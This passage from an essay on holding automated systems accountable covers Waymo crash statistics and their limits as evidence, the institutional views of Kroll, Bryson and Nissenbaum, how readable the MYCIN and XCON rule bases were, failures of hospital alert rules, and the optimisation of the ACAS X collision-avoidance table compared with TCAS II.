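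The total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths and says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference. That figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, so an independent study is useful. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers between 2021 and 2024. During those years, driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a scrape, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's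 crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle and 40% less likely to be hit from behind. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

The result varied between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall reduction in crashes with injuries was 81%, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis. This agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses are not fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues had to take the mileage and crash descriptions from the companies.

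The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. This probably explains some of the difference but not most of it. Airbags inflate in an empty Waymo car too, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% less common. Another worry is that Waymo's cars are newer than most people's. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. The study compared Waymo's cars with recent models and still found 90% fewer injury claims.

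Taken together, this is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers do on the streets where they operate, and gathering it did not require reading the software. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

### When old evidence stops applying

The derivation of 3/n multiplies the same number, 1 − p, by itself n times, so it assumes that the chance of failure stays constant. If the cars move to new conditions, p can change, and the old miles provide little evidence of its new value.

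Waymo's published results cover city streets with hardly any snow and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, interstates and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. If the cars have never driven on a type of road, n is zero and the formula gives no limit, however good their record is elsewhere. The pneumonia network's record had the same weakness. Its accuracy was measured at a hospital where doctors gave asthmatic patients intensive care, and using the network to decide who received that care would have changed those conditions.

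A software update raises a similar problem, because some of the recorded miles were driven by a program that no longer drives the cars. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, but a strict assessor would restart the count after each update. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so the new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it was no worse than they are. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week. At 5 million a week, this would take about three weeks. The 275 million miles needed to show the same for deaths would take more than a year, and by then Waymo would probably have updated the software again.

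Resetting the count to zero is too harsh if the new version behaves much like the old one, but engineers need grounds for believing that it does. They can rerun past situations in simulation, or limit what an update changes. Before each release, Waymo's staff test the new version and review a "safety case", a structured argument that it is safe enough to use. The company is then making claims about the system as well as its record. Written rules have an advantage here because an engineer who changes Tandem's threshold from 80 to 85 can work out exactly which forecasts will now produce a different response, whereas retraining a network can alter its response to almost anything.

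The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Thousands of cars running the same software may meet the same unfamiliar situation on the same evening, for example when a power cut switches off every traffic light in a city. If the software handles it badly, the failures happen together, and millions of miles of ordinary driving would not have revealed the problem beforehand.

London's comparison with drugs is more favourable to learned systems than it should be, because drugs are unusual in staying the same after they are tested. An aspirin tablet made today contains the same molecule as the tablets in the old trials. A company that wants to rely on old trials of a learned system in the same way would have to leave the system unchanged for long periods, which would also delay repairs.

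### Accountability through people and institutions

The institutional argument begins with the people who decide to use a system. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that it is a mistake to call a program inscrutable, because somebody judged it fit for its purpose and must have had grounds for doing so. A forum can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know the finished system does what they wanted. If nobody can answer, Kroll would call this malpractice by the people in charge rather than a mystery about the technology.

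A court could ask why the researchers behind Fox's insulin agent chose that risk score, why they set the penalty for extreme glucose at 100,000 points, and whether 30 simulated patients were enough. It could get the answers from people and documents, without anyone inspecting the network. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, make a similar point about driverless cars. Developers have to choose between more false alarms and more missed pedestrians. Software tools can show which features of an image influenced the network, but only the developers can justify the balance they chose.

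Kroll adds that people can study a system from the outside by measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. Engineers can build any program so that it repeats its past behaviour exactly, and he regards failing to do so where it matters as malpractice too.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes about AI policy, compares AI with banks and governments. Their employees' brains are less transparent than any software, yet societies have held these institutions to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, wants developers to record what code they wrote, who wrote it, when and why, which data and software libraries they used, and how they tested and monitored the result. If a system caused harm, its developer would be liable unless the developer could prove it had taken proper care. She opposes giving AI systems legal personality,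 because a machine doesn't fear punishment and companies could use it as "the ultimate shell company".

Bryson supports her case by claiming that after each death involving a driverless car, the world has learned within a week what the car perceived and why it acted as it did. This is optimistic, because official investigations take longer. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, US investigators took about two months to publish their preliminary findings, but they were able to use the car's logs to reconstruct what its software had detected.

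The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had described the institutional problem in 1996, when almost all software in use consisted of handwritten code. She identified four barriers to accountability:

- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that no single person seems responsible for the harm.
- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors as an unavoidable feature of software, and so as nobody's fault.
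- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine and stop looking for the person behind it.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim the rights to their software while their licences disclaim responsibility for what it does.

None of these barriers depends on whether anyone can read the program. Nissenbaum's examples came from software made of written rules, so they are evidence that such rules do not produce accountability by themselves. Her remedies were also institutional, including clear standards of care for software developers and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm even if no one proves it was careless.

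Learned behaviour raises some of the barriers to accountability. Sarkar's insulin controller involves the developers of the original LLM, the developers of the reinforcement-learning agent it copied, and whoever wrote the safety rules. Selling it would also involve a manufacturer and clinics. Blaming bugs also becomes more tempting, because a wrong dose from a network may look like bad luck, whereas a programmer who types 7 instead of 70 has made a mistake that others can identify. Under strict liability, that excuse would not protect the producer, who would pay in either case.

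### Records that nobody can interpret

A duty to keep records may achieve little if nobody can make sense of them. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* discusses the objection to transparency that publishing a sophisticated algorithm brings only "limited gains in answerability" because such algorithms are usually opaque by nature. Suppose that a pump controlled by a learned model keeps delivering insulin while its user's glucose is falling. The manufacturer could give the court every reading and dose, the training data and all the weights, and the judge might still not learn why the pump didn't stop.

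Kroll and Bryson have a partial answer, because most of the records they want are about human decisions. A judge doesn't need to understand a model's weights to read an email in which an engineer warns that nobody has tested the pump on children. A test report shows what the manufacturer knew before it began selling the pump.

The technical records are also useful if investigators can run the system again. They could feed the pump the same readings, change one at a time, and see when it stops the insulin. They might find that it would have stopped if the latest reading had been 5 mg/dL lower. This is a causal fact about the accident that a lawyer could check. But it concerns one patient on one night, and investigators couldn't tell from it how many other combinations of readings would lead to the same failure, whereas someone reading Tandem's rule could work that out.

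Bryson's rule about liability makes the manufacturer prove that it took care, so any uncertainty left by confusing records counts against it. In an ordinary negligence case, that uncertainty helps the manufacturer, because the injured patient has to show what it did wrong. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to build systems whose behaviour they can defend. It also answers much of the worry about a responsibility gap, since a company can be liable for harm that it couldn't foresee in detail.

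The court still needs a standard of proper care, and Kroll conceded in 2018 that what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour was "almost entirely unexplored". Where the evidence of care is mostly test results, the limits of the 3/n formula also apply to the institutional argument, and they are most severe for rare catastrophes. Compensation also doesn't repair the pump, and after retraining it the manufacturer would need fresh evidence that the fault was gone and that retraining hadn't introduced another.

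Kroll also accepts that good audit data don't create accountability if the authorities fail to act on them. Sometimes the data aren't available. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no national rule requires driverless-car companies to publish their mileage and Waymo's competitors release little or nothing. Having three people read every crash report, as the study did, will become impractical as fleets grow, and IIHS wants a standard national system for reporting crashes and miles. Without one, the public can judge a driverless car by its record only if the company chooses to publish that record.

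## How readable large rule bases turned out to be

Tandem's pump rule, which has two conditions, is plainly readable, and people on both sides of this argument tend to assume that written rules in general are too. But expert systems had hundreds or thousands of rules, and some of the teams that built them published frank accounts of trying to explain and repair those rules.

### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

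Researchers at Stanford University began work on MYCIN in 1972. It advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to treat meningitis before the laboratory identifies the organism, so many of the rules link facts about the patient to likely causes. RULE543, for example, applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. Under the rule, these facts together count as evidence for *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.4, and for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, at 0.2.

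MYCIN used backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as finding the organism, and looked for rules whose conclusions would help. Each condition of those rules then became a goal in turn, until the program needed a fact that only the user could supply. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. A user who wonders what this has to do with antibiotics can type WHY three times and climb the chain:

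1. Under RULE343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. Under RULE395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids.
3. Under RULE543, corticosteroids are evidence for *E. coli* and the other organisms.

The user in this consultation answers no. MYCIN therefore concludes that the patient has had no steroids, and RULE543 fails on its last condition.

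The command HOW works in the other direction. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the record that both commands use. MYCIN stored each goal, the rules it had tried for it, and the condition on which any unsuccessful rule had failed. In one session, a user asks how the program established that an organism can grow with or without oxygen, and MYCIN replies with the rule and its strength, 0.8. The user then asks how it established the result of a stain test, and MYCIN replies "You said so", with the number of the question the user had answered. MYCIN could easily generate these replies in English because its rules used only about 60 building blocks, each with its own template.

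These explanations were faithful, as an LLM's rationale may not be, because MYCIN printed the rules it had used. They also let a critic find weaknesses, including one in RULE395 that anyone could discover by typing WHY a few times. The rule infers that a cause is absent because its effect is absent, and it allows no exceptions. A doctor who forgot that steroids weaken a patient's defences would answer no when asked whether the patient was a compromised host, and MYCIN would then skip the question about steroids.

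### What the trace left out

Clancey hoped to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, but found that the trace explained much less than expected. One rule is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason. A doctor who knows it also knows to break the rule when the child might otherwise die from an infection. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why such a simple rule was so hard to understand.

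MYCIN could therefore give a forum the causal explanation for its advice but not the justification. According to Clancey, expert physicians who believed and followed a rule often couldn't explain why it was correct either, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they had consciously taken.

The order of the conditions also carried information that the rules didn't state. RULE535 concerns adult alcoholics with bacterial meningitis, and it checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. This prevents MYCIN from asking whether a baby is an alcoholic. In logic, "over 17 and alcoholic" means the same as "alcoholic and over 17", so someone tidying the rules might swap the two conditions without expecting any effect. The order of the earlier conditions made MYCIN establish that the patient had meningitis before considering whether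 it was bacterial. That is a sensible way to diagnose, but the program could not explain it.

MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which reflected only the order in which people had entered them. It would ask about alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 came before rule 543. A doctor watching the questions appear could easily have mistaken this order for medical judgement.

Even the vocabulary became harder to interpret. Clancey reports that the term "significance", applied to a laboratory finding, grew to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination. MYCIN could still give correct advice, but a person reading its rules couldn't be sure what the term meant.

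### Why one edit could affect other rules

MYCIN's developers wanted rules that people could change easily. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the project's closing assessment, people were supposed to be able to understand or modify each rule independently of the others. The way MYCIN combined evidence shows why this was only partly possible.

The number attached to a conclusion is a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly the rule supports that conclusion when its conditions definitely hold. If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths a and b, MYCIN combines them as

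a + b · (1 − a)

For an adult alcoholic with bacterial meningitis who is also taking steroids, RULE543 (the steroids rule) gives *E. coli* 0.4 and RULE535 (the alcoholism rule) gives it 0.2, so the total is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. If an expert later raised the figure in the alcoholism rule to 0.3, the total would be 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. The conclusion for such patients would change even though nobody had edited the steroids rule.

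An edit could also affect rules further along a chain. MYCIN treated a condition as true only if its certainty was above 0.2. For an alcoholic patient with no other evidence of *E. coli*, the same edit would raise the certainty from exactly 0.2 to 0.3, so any rule that had *E. coli* as a condition could now apply. To predict the effect of an edit, a maintainer had to check the other rules with the same conclusion and every rule that used that conclusion.

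The numbers were hard to judge individually as well. Clancey explains that a certainty factor in a causal rule usually combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A reader couldn't compare 0.4 with hospital statistics, because part of it might reflect the danger of missing *E. coli*. The formula may also count the same evidence twice. Steroids and alcoholism both weaken the body's defences, so the two rules partly rest on the same fact, but the formula treats them as separate evidence. Neither rule mentions weakened defences, so a reader without medical knowledge would have no reason to suspect an overlap.

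Clancey later described how the team stopped seeing rules as separate modules and began to see the rule base as something people had to design and maintain as a whole. Reading one rule at a time was a poor way to understand the rule base.

### How good MYCIN's advice was

MYCIN nevertheless gave good advice, at least on the cases used to test it in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician who didn't know how the program worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the researchers used to run MYCIN. MYCIN's prescriptions and the treatment the patients had actually received brought the total to ten sets.

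Eight experts from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable, out of 80 | Cases in which most experts accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
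| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, which is too small to mean much. It is more impressive that MYCIN matched the specialists at all, on cases hard enough that the experts often rejected one another's preferred treatments. But there were only ten cases, so even with no missed organisms, the true miss rate could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. Yu and colleagues also mention testing on several hundred other cases but don't give comparable scores.

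The best evidence that MYCIN's advice was sound came from eight experts who compared its output with that of doctors, which they could do without reading its rules. London argues that hospitals should test opaque programs the same way.

MYCIN never entered routine care. Its developers had intended to test it on hospital wards, but according to *Major Lessons from This Work* they never did, and they retired its rules on infectious disease in 1978. They attribute this to what they had learned about how hard it was to introduce such a program into hospitals. A consultation could take half an hour of typing at a terminal, and somebody would have had to keep the drug information up to date. Yu and colleagues listed doctors' acceptance, the effect on patients, cost and the law as open questions. So nobody found out whether MYCIN's explanations would have helped a court or a hospital inquiry after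 a patient had come to harm, which is the question that matters most here.

### XCON, a rule base in daily use

XCON, originally called R1, was a large rule-based system in commercial use. It checked customers' orders for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), added missing parts and worked out how everything fitted together. Unlike TCAS, the rule-based collision-warning system in airliners, XCON was not safety-critical. A mistake usually delayed an order, so XCON is evidence about maintaining rules but not about preventing injuries.

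Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that DEC turned to written rules after three attempts with conventional programming had failed, partly because programmers found it hard to understand how the pieces interacted. The prototype that DEC tested in 1980 had about 750 rules. After more than 50 person-years of further work, the system had about 3,500 and could configure over 97% of the orders for one family of computers.

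The rule base grew partly because DEC kept changing its products and the rules had to change with them, not simply because of careless programming. According to Bobrow and colleagues, about 35% of the added rules dealt with new types of computer and about 15% extended the task, for example to planning where the cables should go. Most of the others refined what the system already did.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 changed rules per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily and each rule was open to inspection, but the system was becoming harder and harder to change, so its governability, as defined earlier, was getting worse.

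The number of pairs of rules suggests why. A set of 750 rules contains about 281,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. Most pairs never affect each other, but a maintainer can't always tell in advance which ones do. XCON worked forwards from the customer's order, applying rules whose conditions matched the current facts. When several rules matched, OPS5, the language XCON was written in, generally chose the one that matched the newest facts and broke ties by choosing the one with more conditions. A programmer who added a condition to make a rule apply less often could therefore also give it priority over another rule, without that priority being written in either rule.

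Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*. They say a major difficulty with large rule bases is that developers usually don't specify what each rule is for. One rule may choose a component, another may check a limit, and a third may only move the program on to its next task, but all three look alike.

DEC responded by rewriting XCON in a new language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". Developers were to group rules by task and state each rule's role, so that a maintainer could find where to make a change and see what else it might affect. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while DEC was still writing the new version, before anyone had years of experience with it.

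Dividing the rules into groups also allowed DEC's staff to specialise. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues say in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993) that the product knowledge in XCON had become too complex for one person to maintain. If an investigator had asked DEC to explain XCON's behaviour as a whole, several people might have had to answer, each for a different part.

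### Hospital alerts that failed silently

Hospitals still use many written rules, often as alerts in electronic patient records. In 2016 Adam Wright, a medical computing researcher, and his colleagues described four failures of such rules at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One alert reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The rule identified the drug by an internal code. When the code changed in another system, nobody updated the rule, and the alert stopped working for patients whose records used the new code. A doctor reading the rule in plain English would have found nothing wrong with it.

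A second alert, which prompted doctors to screen children for lead poisoning, stopped working after someone accidentally edited its rule. In the third case, a software upgrade set off many false alerts. In the fourth, a fault in an outside system for classifying drugs led an alert to recommend aspirin or a similar drug for patients already taking one.

Only the lead-screening failure came from a change to the rule's own text. The others came from a code, an upgrade and a drug list, all outside the rule. Tandem's pump rule also depends on outside information. If a faulty update sent it glucose readings in mmol/L, the unit used in Britain, a normal reading of 5.6 would look far below the limit of 70. The pump would suspend insulin when it shouldn't, and the user would probably notice. A missing reminder is much harder to notice, because doctors don't know which alerts they should have seen.

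Wright's group also surveyed the doctors in charge of information systems at other hospitals. Of those who replied, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction of this kind, and two-thirds had them at least once a year. The survey was preliminary, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. In 2018, Wright and others published a larger collection of 68 malfunctions at 14 American healthcare organisations. Common causes included mistakes in building the rules and the introduction of new codes or terms. The organisations most often learned of a malfunction from a user.

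Readability did little to reveal these faults, because nobody rereads thousands of rules every week to check that they still work. A hospital could have caught the silent failures earlier by counting how often each alert appeared and investigating any sudden or steady fall. Nobody has to read the rule to do this, so it would work equally well for an alert produced by a neural network.

### Keeping rules readable and repairing them

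PROSE, however, is evidence that explicit knowledge can stay readable even when it changes rapidly. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues built the system to configure telephone equipment for AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast as DEC's. They described the products in a language that checked the descriptions for contradictions. One constraint concerned a shelf with seven slots shared by two kinds of circuit board, so two boards of one kind left room for at most five of the other. Engineers who knew the products but not the language could check such statements with a little help. This is the developers' own account, and it includes no measured comparison with XCON.

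Developers can also record their reasons for a rule. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN's rules had fields for the author's name and a written justification. The program couldn't reason with that text, so it was of little use for automated teaching. It would be more useful to a court, because people can read it and a court needs to know who chose the rule and why.

Clancey and colleagues went further by building a successor, NEOMYCIN, which separated medical knowledge from the strategy for using it. One of its general rules was to pursue any unusual causes of a disease. NEOMYCIN could apply this rule to any disease whose causes had the right labels, so the order of its questions followed from a strategy that people could read and dispute. The team needed many hours with the original authors to work out what MYCIN's rules were for, even though the rules were only a few years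 old. If the team had waited longer, some of those authors might not have been available.

XPLAIN, which William Swartout developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1980, avoided this kind of reconstruction. Swartout wrote down medical facts and principles of treatment, and a program used them to generate advice software for digitalis, a heart drug. XPLAIN recorded how it had derived each part of the software. If a doctor asked why the software needed the patient's calcium level, it could answer that high calcium can contribute to a dangerous heart rhythm and is therefore a reason to reduce the dose. The recorded justification continued to match the code as long as developers made changes by revising the medical principles and regenerating the software, instead of editing the code directly.

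Even a carefully structured rule base needs continual attention, so a company that promises readable rules has to keep paying people to maintain them. Clancey came to believe that the meanings of terms inevitably broaden as people add to a rule base, and that better representations can't prevent it. Experts also have to spend time recording the reasons for rules, which they may find hard to express.

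Written rules have a clearer advantage when someone needs to correct a fault. As with Tandem's threshold, an expert who changed the 8 in MYCIN's tetracycline rule to a 7 could tell exactly which patients the change would affect: seven-year-olds. A change to a certainty factor spreads further, but through connections that a program can list. MYCIN could already search for every rule that supported a particular organism, as Scott and colleagues describe. A maintainer could also rerun old cases to see which recommendations had changed.

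Bobrow and colleagues describe how DEC sorted reports of problems with XCON into five categories. The first four were errors in the description of a component, incorrect rules, missing rules and errors in the data for an order, and DEC made a specific person responsible for each. The fifth was for reports in which XCON had been right and the person reporting the problem was confused.

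## Whether optimised behaviour can be checked as well as written rules: aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation engineers ran into the same maintenance problem as DEC, but in a system that protects lives. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) uses handwritten rules to tell airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Its intended successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table of numbers that a computer calculated. Engineers have run both systems through the same simulated encounters, and researchers have compared hundreds of billions of the table's decisions with a mathematical proof. Few replacements for rule-based systems have been studied so closely.

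### How TCAS II decides

TCAS II, the version on large airliners, sends a radio signal every second and works out the distance and altitude of nearby aircraft from their replies. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how the program then identifies threats. It estimates the time until the aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by the speed at which they are closing. For example, two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds left. If the time is below a threshold and the aircraft will also be too close in altitude, the program treats the other aircraft as a threat.

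It then predicts the result of a climb and a descent. It assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. It generally picks the direction that leaves more room, although it avoids making the aircraft cross each other's altitude if it can. If both leave the same room, it chooses the descent. Finally, it looks for the gentlest instruction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart, which may be only "do not climb". If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

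These steps are simple, but they need many exceptions. If an aircraft half a nautical mile away is drifting closer at 10 knots, dividing distance by speed gives three minutes, but a slight turn could bring the two aircraft together much sooner. The designers therefore added a second formula, which estimates when the other aircraft will enter a safety zone instead of when it will arrive. Other rules and settings handle noisy sensors, slow pilots and encounters with several aircraft at once.

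By 2010 the logic contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost", according to Kochenderfer and colleagues. When engineers tried to correct one fault in the timing calculation, the change had unexpected effects elsewhere. Michael Castle, a systems engineer advising the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a conference that only "a small set of people" really understood the pseudocode, the structured description of the logic (Flight Safety Foundation, 2014). The FAA had to rely on those people for every change.

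The kind of traceability DO-178C requires would not have prevented this. The pseudocode is the requirement that manufacturers implement, so their code could match it line by line even if nobody remembered why a line was there.

TCAS II also alerts pilots too often. Castle said that more than 80% of its alerts occurred when the aircraft were safely and intentionally separated. Pilots who keep hearing unnecessary alerts may stop trusting them, which could make the system less safe. The Air Current, an aviation news service, cites FAA figures showing that 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend.

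### The missing reversal at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. But an air traffic controller had told the passenger crew to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and they collided, killing 71 people, 52 of them children.

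According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the passenger jet was descending and instructing the cargo crew to climb instead. The program had rules for reversing an instruction, but they did not allow it in this situation. The designers had based the logic on a single prediction of how pilots would behave, and the passenger crew behaved differently.

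Because the logic was written down, engineers could find what was missing and add it. The correction went into version 7.1, whose standard was published in 2008, six years after the accident. Kochenderfer and colleagues accept that this fixed the specific problem but argue that making the logic robust in general would take a different design. Engineers can add a rule for each kind of disobedience they have seen, but those rules may not cover a crew that disobeys in a new way.

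### How ACAS X turns costs into a table

The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009 with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped to develop TCAS. Engineers describe how aircraft and pilots behave and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best advice for every situation, so the engineers no longer write rules about when to climb.

The description starts with a set of states. In the 2010 report's simplified version, a state consists of five numbers: the difference in altitude, the time until the aircraft are closest, the vertical speed of each aircraft, and the instruction already in force. The actions are the instructions the system can give, including no instruction at all. For each state and action, a probabilistic model gives the chances of the possible states one second later, including the possibility that pilots respond late.

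The engineers then assign costs. They count a near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, as the worst outcome. Castle gave an example in which a near collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. The cost of an action is then

expected cost = probability of a near collision + 0.01 if the system alerts

Suppose that the chance of a near collision is 0.02 without an alert and 0.001 with one. (These probabilities are illustrative.) The costs are

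no alert: 0.02

alert: 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011

The alert has the lower expected penalty, so the system gives it. With these weights, an alert is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. If the chance were 0.008 without an alert, the system would not give one, even if it could remove the danger completely. Somebody has to decide that this is acceptable, and the decision is visible in the choice of 0.01.

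Real encounters last many seconds, and the system can change its advice every second. The computer therefore uses dynamic programming, starting at the end of the encounter and working backwards. At the moment when the aircraft are closest, states inside the near-collision zone have a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0. The computer then considers every state one second earlier. For each action, it averages the costs of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the action itself. It stores the results, and the lowest one becomes the cost of that state. Then it goes back another second and repeats the calculation.

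The state in the example above has a cost of 0.011, because that is the cost of its best action. Suppose that one second earlier, waiting would lead to that state with a probability of 30%, and to a safer state with a cost of 0.001 with a probability of 70%. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 0.011 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.004, whereas the cost of an immediate alert is at least 0.01. The system waits, because the problem will probably resolve itself and there will still be time to act if it doesn't.

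The model has more possible paths than the universe has particles, but the computer doesn't have to list them. In 2012 the whole calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates which states the aircraft might be in, looks up the penalty for each action and chooses the action with the lowest. In one of Castle's examples, the penalty was 0.8 for staying silent and 0.1 for telling the pilot to level off, so the system gave the instruction.

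The table is too large to read from beginning to end, but engineers can plot parts of it. Kochenderfer and colleagues published such plots for a simplified model, with altitude on one axis and time on the other. One plot had a notch where the system delayed its alert because the aircraft were at almost the same altitude and it was better to wait and see which would end up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay. The same plot showed no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision, which would be alarming in a real system. The model assumed that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, so a later alert would have been useless. The plot exposed this unrealistic assumption, and the late alerts appeared when the engineers allowed for faster pilots.

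The computer calculates the best action under a model that people supply, to within the precision of the table, and repeating the calculation gives the same result. The Air Current describes the table as the product of machine learning, which is a loose use of the term because the computer doesn't learn by trial and error or from examples. The calculation can still produce behaviour that nobody wrote down or expected, as the notch shows, so the case is relevant to learned systems, although it is easier to check than most of them.

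### Simulated results and slow adoption

In 2014 Castle reported that ACAS X, when it combined several sources of tracking data, had a near-collision probability about 40% to 60% of TCAS II's and issued 30% to 40% fewer alerts. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) gave similar figures for safety. More recent figures in The Air Current show a smaller gain in safety and a larger reduction in alerts.

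| Source | Collision risk compared with TCAS II | Alerts compared with TCAS II |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | 47% lower | 40% fewer |
| Castle, 2014 | 40% to 60% lower | 30% to 40% fewer |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2015 | 59% lower | 25% fewer unnecessary disruptive alerts |
| The Air Current, early 2026 | 20% lower | 65% fewer nuisance alerts |

The rows count different kinds of alert and probably use different sets of encounters, so they don't form a proper trend. Still, the last row is what we would expect if the designers had gradually given up some of the extra safety for fewer interruptions. This may be worthwhile if pilots take the remaining alerts more seriously, but the simulations can show that only if they model pilots' trust correctly.

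The 2012 tests also showed that ACAS X gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS II on approaches to parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. The engineers had not included parallel approaches in the model, so the computer had optimised the advice without accounting for them. The team found this fault by replaying recorded radar tracks of more than 100,000 real encounters and comparing the two systems, and could not have found it by looking for an incorrect rule.

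These results all come from simulation. TCAS II has a long record in service, and between the US mandate of 1993 and January 2025 no American airliner was involved in a midair collision. ACAS X has flown in tests, including more than 120 planned encounters in 2013, but it has no comparable record. Because midair collisions are so rare, building such a record would take many years of service.

Regulators approved the design long before anyone sold it. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), gives the timeline for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. The FAA's equipment order took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. By September 2023 the industry had revised its technical standard, but no company had applied for certification of an ACAS Xa product. European rules still required TCAS II, although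 regulators were working on a change. According to The Air Current, the FAA had yet to certify a commercial version in early 2026. In March 2026 the agency issued a separate order that allows companies to certify ACAS Xu, the version for large drones.

Airlines have little reason to pay for ACAS Xa because they already have a system that meets the rules. Hardware is not the main cause of the delay. Aerospace America describes the change from TCAS II to ACAS Xa as a software upgrade, because both run on the same components and give the crew the same kind of alerts.

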